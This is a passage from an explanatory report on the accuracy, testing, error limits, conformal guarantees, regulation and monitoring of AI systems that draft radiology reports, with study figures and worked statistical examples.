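The largest comparison comes from Aidoc, a company that sells AI tools for radiology. Its First Read system, which is still investigational, drafts reports from CT scans and X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the company's preliminary results from more than 20,000 cases. Specialist radiologists graded reports written with and without First Read on a scale adapted from RADPEER, and they did not know which reports were which.

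On CT, the reviewers found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of the reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. On chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%. Aidoc describes these as relative reductions of 45% and 31%. The absolute reductions were 20 discrepant reports per 1,000 CT scans and 15 per 1,000 chest X-rays, which would still be a worthwhile improvement in a large hospital.

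Whether First Read caused the improvement depends on how cases ended up in each group. If radiologists used it more on routine scans, or if the more careful radiologists were more eager to try it, the reports would have differed even if the software had no effect. The base rate is also much lower than in Seoul, where readers found significant misses in 30.3% of the radiologists' X-ray reports. Reviewers doing a hospital's routine quality checks evidently apply a different standard from researchers comparing six reports on a very sick patient.

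In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists independently reported each patient's images, one by editing a draft from the model Janus-Pro-CXR and the other from scratch, so both sets of reports covered the same cases. The edited drafts averaged 4.36 for quality and 4.30 for agreement, compared with 4.12 and 4.14 for the reports written from scratch. The scores of the edited drafts also varied less, so the drafts may have helped mainly by preventing the weakest reports. A senior radiologist revised the juniors' reports before the hospital issued them, which may have removed some of the difference.

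Hong also led a reader study of AIRead drafts, in which five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that the radiologists' sensitivity rose with the drafts from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum and from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural abnormalities. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* notes that the study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

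Higher sensitivity shows that the radiologists picked up correct findings from the drafts, but not that they rejected the false ones. In Lim and colleagues' study, CT did not confirm more than half of AIRead's reports of cardiomegaly. If radiologists accept such statements along with the useful ones, their sensitivity will rise while their reports become less faithful to the image. The net effect on quality can't show how often this happens. To count the errors radiologists adopt, a study would have to grade both the draft and the signed report against the image, and compare them with a report written without a draft. The Janus-Pro-CXR design lacks only the grading of the draft. Researchers could also plant known errors in some of the drafts, as long as a second radiologist corrected them before they could affect a patient's care.

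### Time saved

Most of the drafting studies also measured time, and the savings vary a great deal.

| Setting | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AIRead drafts, chest X-rays | 34.2 seconds | 19.8 seconds |
| AI-assisted reporting, all chest X-rays | 2 minutes | 32 seconds |
| AI-assisted reporting, normal chest X-rays | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| AI assistance, brain MRI | 61 seconds | 53 seconds |

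The second and third rows are medians from *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, and the brain MRI figures come from Huang and colleagues' review. The studies time different parts of the work, so the rows aren't comparable. In the brain MRI study, drafting the impression increased the time radiologists spent editing and the number of changes they made.

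Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in Chicago, built its own drafting tool and tested it on 12,000 X-ray interpretations. Applied Radiology's *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025), a news release, reports a 15.5% gain in documentation efficiency with no loss of accuracy. This is far smaller than the saving in the table's second row, possibly because the Northwestern radiologists were already quick or checked the drafts more thoroughly.

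Less typing is a clear benefit, but spending less time looking at the image may not be. The largest time saving in the table is for X-rays described as normal in the final report. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a separate study of 18,680 chest X-rays that found the same pattern on a smaller scale. AI cut reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when it found nothing, and made no difference when there were findings. Some of this saving is harmless because a normal draft needs no typing. But the only possible error in a normal draft is an omission, and a radiologist who signs after 12 seconds has had little time to look for one.

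## What level of error is acceptable for clinical use?

A safety limit for AI-generated draft reports has to specify which errors count, how often they may occur, and how the hospital will use the drafts. A minimum score, such as a GREEN score of 0.80, would be the simplest rule, but a draft with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.80 whether the error is an understated effusion or a missed tension pneumothorax. The score also depends on how the hospital's radiologists write, and nobody can calculate it for a new patient, who has no reference report yet. A minimum score can still help a hospital reject a poor model early.

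### Triage, editing and autonomous reporting

Suppose a model drafts reports on 1,000 emergency X-rays, ten of which show a pneumothorax. It reports nine of the ten, but also reports 50 pneumothoraces that don't exist.

This error rate may be acceptable for triage, where the drafts only decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. The radiologist reads 59 X-rays early, dismisses 50 of them as false alarms, and reaches the tenth pneumothorax in the usual order. If radiologists edit the drafts, they have to delete 50 false findings and notice the one pneumothorax that a draft wrongly rules out, so the outcome depends on how carefully they check. If the drafts go straight to the referring doctors, 50 patients may get a needless scan or even a chest drain, and one may go home with a collapsed lung.

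Companies that sell autonomous reporting avoid part of this problem by reporting only normal images. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, looks for 75 abnormalities and writes a report only if it finds none, according to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. Its reports therefore never contain an invented abnormality, and the error limit only has to cover omissions.

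The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes a similar product for breast screening. Its maker, Vara, says around 97% of screening images are normal, so a program that called every mammogram normal would be about 97% accurate. The limit on error therefore has to apply to the share of abnormal images that the program signs off as normal.

### Ten statements at 97%

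An error limit can apply to individual statements or to whole reports, and a low error rate per statement can mean a much higher one per report. If each statement in a ten-statement report has an independent 97% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%.

| Statements that are correct | Error-free reports, 10 statements each | Error-free reports, 20 statements each |
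|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% |

Errors tend to cluster in reports on difficult X-rays, so more reports are error-free than if the same number of errors were spread evenly. If 97% of statements are correct, as many as 97% of reports could in theory be error-free, with all the errors in a few completely wrong reports. So a hospital has to measure the share of error-free reports directly.

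Drafting tools have a harder task than older radiology AI because they cover so many findings. An executive at the imaging company DeepHealth explains in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) that developers used to validate a tool mainly on its sensitivity to one finding, whereas a drafting tool also has to be highly specific. Suppose a model checks for 100 findings and wrongly reports each in 1% of patients who don't have it. If these mistakes are independent, 63% of healthy patients will get at least one false finding. To bring that down to about 10%, the model would need a false-positive rate of 0.1% per finding.

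A limit on the percentage of false statements is easy to meet by padding the report. A draft with one false statement out of five is 80% correct, and adding 15 true statements about normal anatomy raises this to 95% without removing the error. Omissions don't affect this percentage. For errors that could harm a patient, a limit on the number per report is safer.

### Working back from the signed report

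Patients are affected by the report that the radiologist signs, so a hospital can set its limit there and work back to the draft. Rearranging the previous section's formula for errors in signed reports, and ignoring those that the radiologist adds, gives

errors allowed in drafts = errors allowed in signed reports / (1 − share the radiologist catches)

The next table applies this to an invented error budget, with a separate limit for each level of severity.

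| Severity | Limit per 1,000 signed reports | Share caught | Limit per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 80% | 5 |
| Significant but not urgent | 20 | 60% | 50 |

If radiologists catch only 60% of the urgent errors, the limit for drafts halves to 2.5. The limit for an autonomous system is 1, because no one catches its errors.

The share of errors that radiologists catch is the least reliable number in this calculation, because they may come to trust the drafts too much. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that this automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because there is less time to consider other information.

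That is a reason for caution about Hartford HealthCare's plan, which Palmer describes, to start testing Aidoc's First Read in emergency departments and intensive care. Barry Stein, a radiologist there, argues that clinicians in these departments are probably already the most comfortable with reading X-rays. He could be right, and the concern could still apply. To find out how many errors its staff catch, the hospital would need to have them review drafts with known errors.

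Minor errors matter less for safety, but they take time to correct, so even a draft that is safe enough to edit may not be worth the time. Aidoc's chief executive told Palmer that a draft must be very accurate to be useful, because radiologists gain nothing from a tool they don't trust. Many earlier detection tools failed in practice because radiologists had to double-check too many alerts.

### Compared with radiologists

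Radiologists may not be able to meet an absolute limit on errors. If the limit for significant errors in chest X-ray reports were 5%, radiologists at Aidoc's test sites would meet it (4.8%) but those in Seoul would not (30.3%), mostly because the patients and reviewers differed. Beating the normal template is a reasonable minimum, but a model that does so can still be much worse than a radiologist.

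The right comparison depends on how the system is used. An autonomous system's reports should be compared with radiologists' reports. When a system drafts reports for radiologists to edit, the signed reports should be at least as good as those the same radiologists would write without the drafts, so the drafts' error rate alone doesn't determine whether the system is acceptable.

Researchers usually test such a claim with a non-inferiority trial. They choose a margin, the largest increase in errors they would accept, and try to rule out anything worse. If both groups really have an error rate p and the margin is d, the number of reports needed in each group is roughly

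n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 sets a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a model that is exactly d worse, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of passing an equally good one. With an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.0009, or about 1,570 reports per group.

| Margin | Reports per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 570 |
| 3 points | about 1,570 |
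| 1 point | about 14,130 |

If the model's true error rate is 11% and the radiologists' is 10%, only two points of a 3-point margin remain, and the trial needs about 3,690 reports per group. Having the model and the radiologists report on the same X-rays can reduce the number needed. If both have a true error rate of 10%, and half of the X-rays that one gets wrong are also ones the other gets wrong, about 870 X-rays are enough, each with two reports.

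The choice of margin is partly a value judgement. A margin of three percentage points allows up to 30 extra faulty reports per 1,000, which may be tolerable for minor errors. But if urgent errors normally occur in 0.5% of reports, the same margin would allow that rate to rise sevenfold, to 3.5%. Inconsistent grading also favours the model, because random mistakes by the reviewers make the two groups look more alike. A trial that finds no difference is therefore convincing only if the reviewers can reliably recognise errors.

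### No serious errors in 300 reports

A test can miss rare errors entirely. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 independent reports is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When a test finds no serious errors, dividing three by the number of reports gives the approximate upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would therefore require about 3,000 reports without a serious error.

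Sensitivity to a rare finding is harder to test, because only patients who have the finding count. If 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, developers need an ordinary sample of 30,000 to get 300 positive cases. They can instead collect positive cases deliberately, but not for every finding a draft might mention. Louis Blankemeier, who runs the drafting company Cognita, told Palmer that testing each finding separately would be infeasible. A combined test of many rare findings is more practical, although a good average could hide a finding that the model always misses.

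Processing many studies without a reported incident doesn't show that a system makes no serious errors. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company says that it has processed more than 16 million studies with no reported serious incidents. This record covers its existing products and includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Reviewers would have to reread the images to find any serious errors that nobody noticed.

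### The threshold of a statement checker

A hospital could also run a checker on each draft and show the radiologist which statements look doubtful. Suppose 10% of a model's statements are wrong, and the checker accepts 90% of the right statements and 24% of the wrong ones. The BRACE-trained verifiers had about these rates on artificial errors, although they compared statements with a report instead of the image. For 1,000 statements, the result is:

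| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Total | 834 | 166 | 1,000 |

The checker accepts 834 statements, of which 24 (about 3%) are wrong. It flags another 166, of which 90 (54%) are actually correct. If each report has ten statements, errors are independent, and the radiologist corrects every flagged error, the share of reports without a false statement rises from 35% to 78%. The other 22% still contain at least one false statement that the checker accepted. The checker also doesn't flag omissions, because it only checks statements that are in the report.

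A more accurate report-writing model makes the checker's alarms less useful. If only 3% of the model's statements are wrong, 0.8% of the statements the same checker accepts are wrong, but 81% of its alarms are false. Radiologists who dismiss four out of five alarms may stop taking them seriously.

The threshold for flagging a statement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a needless check, the checker should flag a statement whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/21, or just under 5%. If a missed error is 200 times as bad, as it might be when a report wrongly rules out a pneumothorax, the threshold drops to about 0.5%. A single threshold for all findings would either let through dangerous errors or give the radiologist too many alerts about minor findings, such as degenerative changes in the spine.

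### Calibration

These thresholds work only if the checker's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that statements given a 5% chance of being wrong are wrong 5% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the statements into groups by predicted probability (ten groups in the Jev study), find the gap between the average prediction and the actual rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

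Huang and colleagues fitted a correction to Jev's probabilities on half of the ReXErr studies and tested it on the other half. The calibration error fell from 0.124 to 0.008, or from an average of about 12 percentage points to less than one. The correction, isotonic regression, adjusts the probabilities to match the observed rates without reversing the order of any two statements. It therefore makes the probabilities more accurate but doesn't make Jev better at separating right statements from wrong ones. An ordinary text-comparison model ended up with a slightly lower calibration error, 0.006, even though it was slightly worse than Jev at detecting factual errors.

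The correction also depends on how common errors are. Researchers had deliberately altered about 45% of the sentences in this test. If the calibrated checker gives a sentence a 50% chance of being wrong, the same evidence would imply a chance of about 12% in drafts where only 10% of sentences are wrong. A hospital that used the probabilities unchanged would flag far too many statements. Huang and colleagues recommend calibrating on the intended data. To check faithfulness, those data would need labels from radiologists who had read the images, whereas Jev's labels came from comparing sentences with the original reports.

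### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use past cases to choose a threshold that guarantees a stated error rate for new ones. They work with any report-writing model, even a bad one, but only if the new cases resemble the past ones.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, apply the idea to sets of drafts. Their method has the model write one draft at a time. It discards a draft if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set, and it stops when its confidence in the whole set is high enough or it reaches the maximum number of attempts. The three cut-offs come from a calibration set, a collection of X-rays for which the researchers can check whether a draft is admissible. For each combination of cut-offs, a statistical test asks whether the failure rate could exceed the chosen limit ε, and the method keeps only combinations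 that pass. Sometimes none do. The guarantee is

P( P(the set contains at least one admissible draft, given the calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.30 and δ = 0.05, for example, there is at least a 95% chance of drawing a calibration set whose cut-offs give at least 70% of new X-rays a set of drafts that includes an admissible one. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and new cases to be independent samples from the same population. It is also an average over patients, so the method could fail much more often for those in intensive care.

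The guarantee doesn't identify the admissible draft. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, object that somebody still has to find it by hand. Their own method starts with one draft per X-ray and selects the drafts that a hospital can trust, leaving the rest to radiologists. It guarantees that

E( selected drafts that are unacceptable / all selected drafts ) ≤ α

where E is the average over repeated samples of calibration and new cases, and the ratio is zero if the method selects nothing. With α = 0.10, at most 10% of the selected drafts are unacceptable on average, though the share in any one batch can be higher. The new cases have to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that their order carries no information.

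To select drafts, Gui and colleagues first train a program to predict whether a draft is acceptable. Most of its evidence comes from having the model write 20 reports on the same X-ray and measuring how similar they are. The method then gives each new draft a p-value:

p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration drafts that the program rated at least as highly) / (number of calibration drafts + 1)

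Suppose there are 199 calibration drafts, and three of the unacceptable ones were rated at least as high as a new draft. The new draft's p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02. With 100 new drafts and α = 0.10, the method ranks them from lowest to highest p-value and selects every draft up to the last one whose p-value is at most 0.10 times its rank divided by 100. If the draft with a p-value of 0.02 ranks 20th, it meets its threshold of 0.02, so the method selects at least 20 drafts. In tests on MIMIC-CXR, the average error rate stayed within the chosen limit, and 500 X-rays with reference reports were enough to make the method useful.

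### Twelve matching labels out of 14

The value of the guarantee depends on the definition of "acceptable". Gui and colleagues accept a draft if at least 12 of its 14 CheXbert labels match those of the reference report, counting each label as either present or not.

Suppose the reference report describes a tension pneumothorax and no other abnormality, and the draft describes a normal chest. The two reports differ on the "pneumothorax" and "no finding" labels but match on the other 12, so the draft is acceptable by this rule. A hospital could select only drafts that meet the rule, keep the error rate within the promised 10%, and still send out a normal report for every patient whose only abnormality was a pneumothorax.

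In the running example, removing a true statement would even turn the draft from a fail into a pass. The draft fails because three of its labels differ from the reference (pleural effusion, fracture and cardiomegaly). If the model left out the old rib fracture, only two would differ and the draft would pass, although it would still incorrectly rule out the effusion and report an enlarged heart that isn't there.

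Gui and colleagues write that the guarantee means the approved reports match what a human expert would find. That claim is too strong for a rule that allows two mismatches. They acknowledge that CheXbert can disagree with human evaluation and suggest using human labels instead. Their selection method would work unchanged with a stricter definition, though it would probably select fewer drafts.

### Sets of five to ten drafts

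Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested the set-based approach against radiologists' verdicts. They calibrated two methods on 196 X-rays: Conformal Language Modeling (CLM) and SCOPE-Gen, which usually returns smaller sets. MedGemma wrote ten drafts for each X-ray, and a draft counted as acceptable if its CheXbert F1 reached a cut-off. They then used the 97 X-rays from the CLARITY study to check how often a set contained a draft that radiologists had judged admissible. The table gives the results for a target of 70%, with ranges covering two versions of each method.

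| F1 cut-off | SCOPE-Gen: drafts per set | SCOPE-Gen: sets with an admissible draft | CLM: drafts per set | CLM: sets with an admissible draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.7–5.0 | 67–68% | 9.6–9.9 | 75–76% |
| 0.5 | 6.4–7.0 | 71% | No valid setting | No valid setting |
| 0.6 | No valid setting | No valid setting | No valid setting | No valid setting |

SCOPE-Gen narrowly missed the target with the loosest cut-off, while CLM met it by returning nearly every draft. Neither could produce a finite set with the strictest cut-off. The guarantee applied to the CheXbert definition, but the test used the radiologists' definition, so the shortfall doesn't contradict the mathematics. The test also used a single split of a small dataset.

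Calibrating on the radiologists' own verdicts didn't solve the problem. This left only 77 X-rays for calibration and 20 for testing, so Kontogeorgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random splits. The more stable version of SCOPE-Gen reached 73% but needed an average of 8.6 of the ten drafts. One version of CLM found a valid setting in only six of the splits, and the other in only three.

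MedGemma seems to be the main obstacle. In one run with a lower target, CLM returned all ten drafts for every X-ray, and 77% of these sets contained an admissible draft. No choice of threshold could have helped with the other 23%. MedGemma tends to fail repeatedly on the same X-rays. Since 39.4% of all drafts were admissible, three drafts per X-ray would have been enough to reach 78% if failures had been independent.

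Sets this large are hard to justify in practice. The radiologists in the study judged 69% of the original reports admissible. A radiologist would have to read at least five MedGemma drafts to get about the same chance of an acceptable report as one original report gives, and would then still have to work out which draft it was.

### What regulators have authorised

Three companies have received the US FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation for software that drafts reports from images. The designation gives a company more regular contact with the agency, more flexible trial designs and priority review, but it doesn't permit the company to sell the product.

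| Product | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | Drafts chest X-ray reports | FDA Breakthrough designation, March 2026 |
| Aidoc First Read | Drafts chest X-ray reports | FDA Breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Drafts radiology reports | FDA Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks suspected abnormalities | FDA clearance, September 2026 |
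| Oxipit ChestEye | Writes preliminary chest X-ray reports | European CE certification |
| Oxipit ChestLink | Issues final reports on normal chest X-rays | European CE mark |

*Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes Cognita's designation as reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports the designation for First Read. According to Palmer, First Read's designation applies specifically to detecting and describing four life-threatening findings, which is much narrower than drafting a complete report. As of June 2026, the FDA had authorised none of these drafting tools, and hospitals were using them in research studies with ethics-board approval.

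Harrison.ai likewise states that its software is for investigational use only. It says that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation, although two of the company's four have. Its announcement reports that the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that unaided radiologists had missed, averaged over 14 important findings. We can't tell whether the drafts would meet an error limit without also knowing how many false findings they contained.

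Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a detection tool built on a foundation model, so the FDA has been willing to clear this kind of technology for a narrower task than generating reports.

European companies can already sell some reporting tools. MedImaging describes ChestEye as a CE-certified system that produces a standardised preliminary report covering 75 findings. Oxipit states in *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* that ChestLink is certified as Class IIb. Both products work from a fixed list of findings, so their certification is not evidence that a model that can write anything about an image has met a European standard for faithfulness.

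Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that summarises a radiologist's own findings and suggests a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the text. The researcher Bill Lotter, quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, considers this a reversal of the agency's 2022 position. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains under FDA oversight.

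Some products combine the two steps. HOPPR's Presto, which went on sale in June 2026, puts findings from AI models that the practice has chosen into the radiologist's template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). In the FDA's example, the findings come from a radiologist, not another program. The difference matters for faithfulness because if a model's finding is false, a report that summarizes it accurately will also be false.

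The FDA has also rejected the idea that review by a radiologist makes testing unnecessary. Harrison.ai had petitioned it to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from premarket review, arguing in part that radiologists readily notice changes that affect safety. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency replied in April 2026 that the true state of the patient's disease may not be known before a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis. The FDA added that, over several years, it had put on hold every application it later cleared under one product code, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing. This software does not draft reports, but the FDA's objection applies even more strongly to software that does, because a draft contains many more claims to check.

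Professional bodies have concentrated on procedures. The American College of Radiology (2026) approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. AuntMinnie's *ACR issues draft of AI practice parameters, technical standards* lists the draft's subjects, which include governance, bias, clinical validation and monitoring in real use, but not a maximum error rate. Omitting one is sensible in a document that covers every kind of imaging AI, but it leaves each hospital to choose its own limit.

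### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes its trial can get worse when the hospital buys a new scanner, starts treating different patients or installs an update. These changes can also invalidate a calibrated threshold or a conformal guarantee, because new cases no longer resemble those used for calibration. Local testing should start before deployment. For ChestLink, Oxipit does this by running the clinic's own X-rays through the software.

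Once the system is in clinical use, the easiest signal to monitor is how much radiologists edit the drafts. A sudden increase in deleted findings is a good reason to investigate. A decrease is ambiguous, because the drafts may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking them. To tell which, a second radiologist has to read a random sample of the images without seeing the drafts, then compare their findings with both the drafts and the signed reports. The sample must include reports that nobody edited, because any errors in those drafts went uncorrected.

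A hospital that checks only a small sample of reports may take months to notice a rise in errors. Suppose it rereads 200 signed reports a month, expects significant errors in 2% of them and investigates if it finds nine or more. It will raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the hospital has only a 41% chance of noticing in the first month and a 79% chance within three. If 1 in 1,000 reports contains an urgent error, the sample will include one only about once every five months, so the hospital also needs to follow up individual cases, for example by comparing X-ray reports with CT scans taken soon afterwards.

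Pooling data from many hospitals would help with rare errors. The American College of Radiology runs a registry for this purpose, Assess-AI. In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition*, it also describes a possible accreditation programme under which hospitals would oversee AI models before, during and after deployment. However, if a model starts missing effusions, doctors will have acted on its reports before a monthly sample reveals the problem. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limits of monitoring as a safeguard among the FDA's reasons for keeping premarket review.
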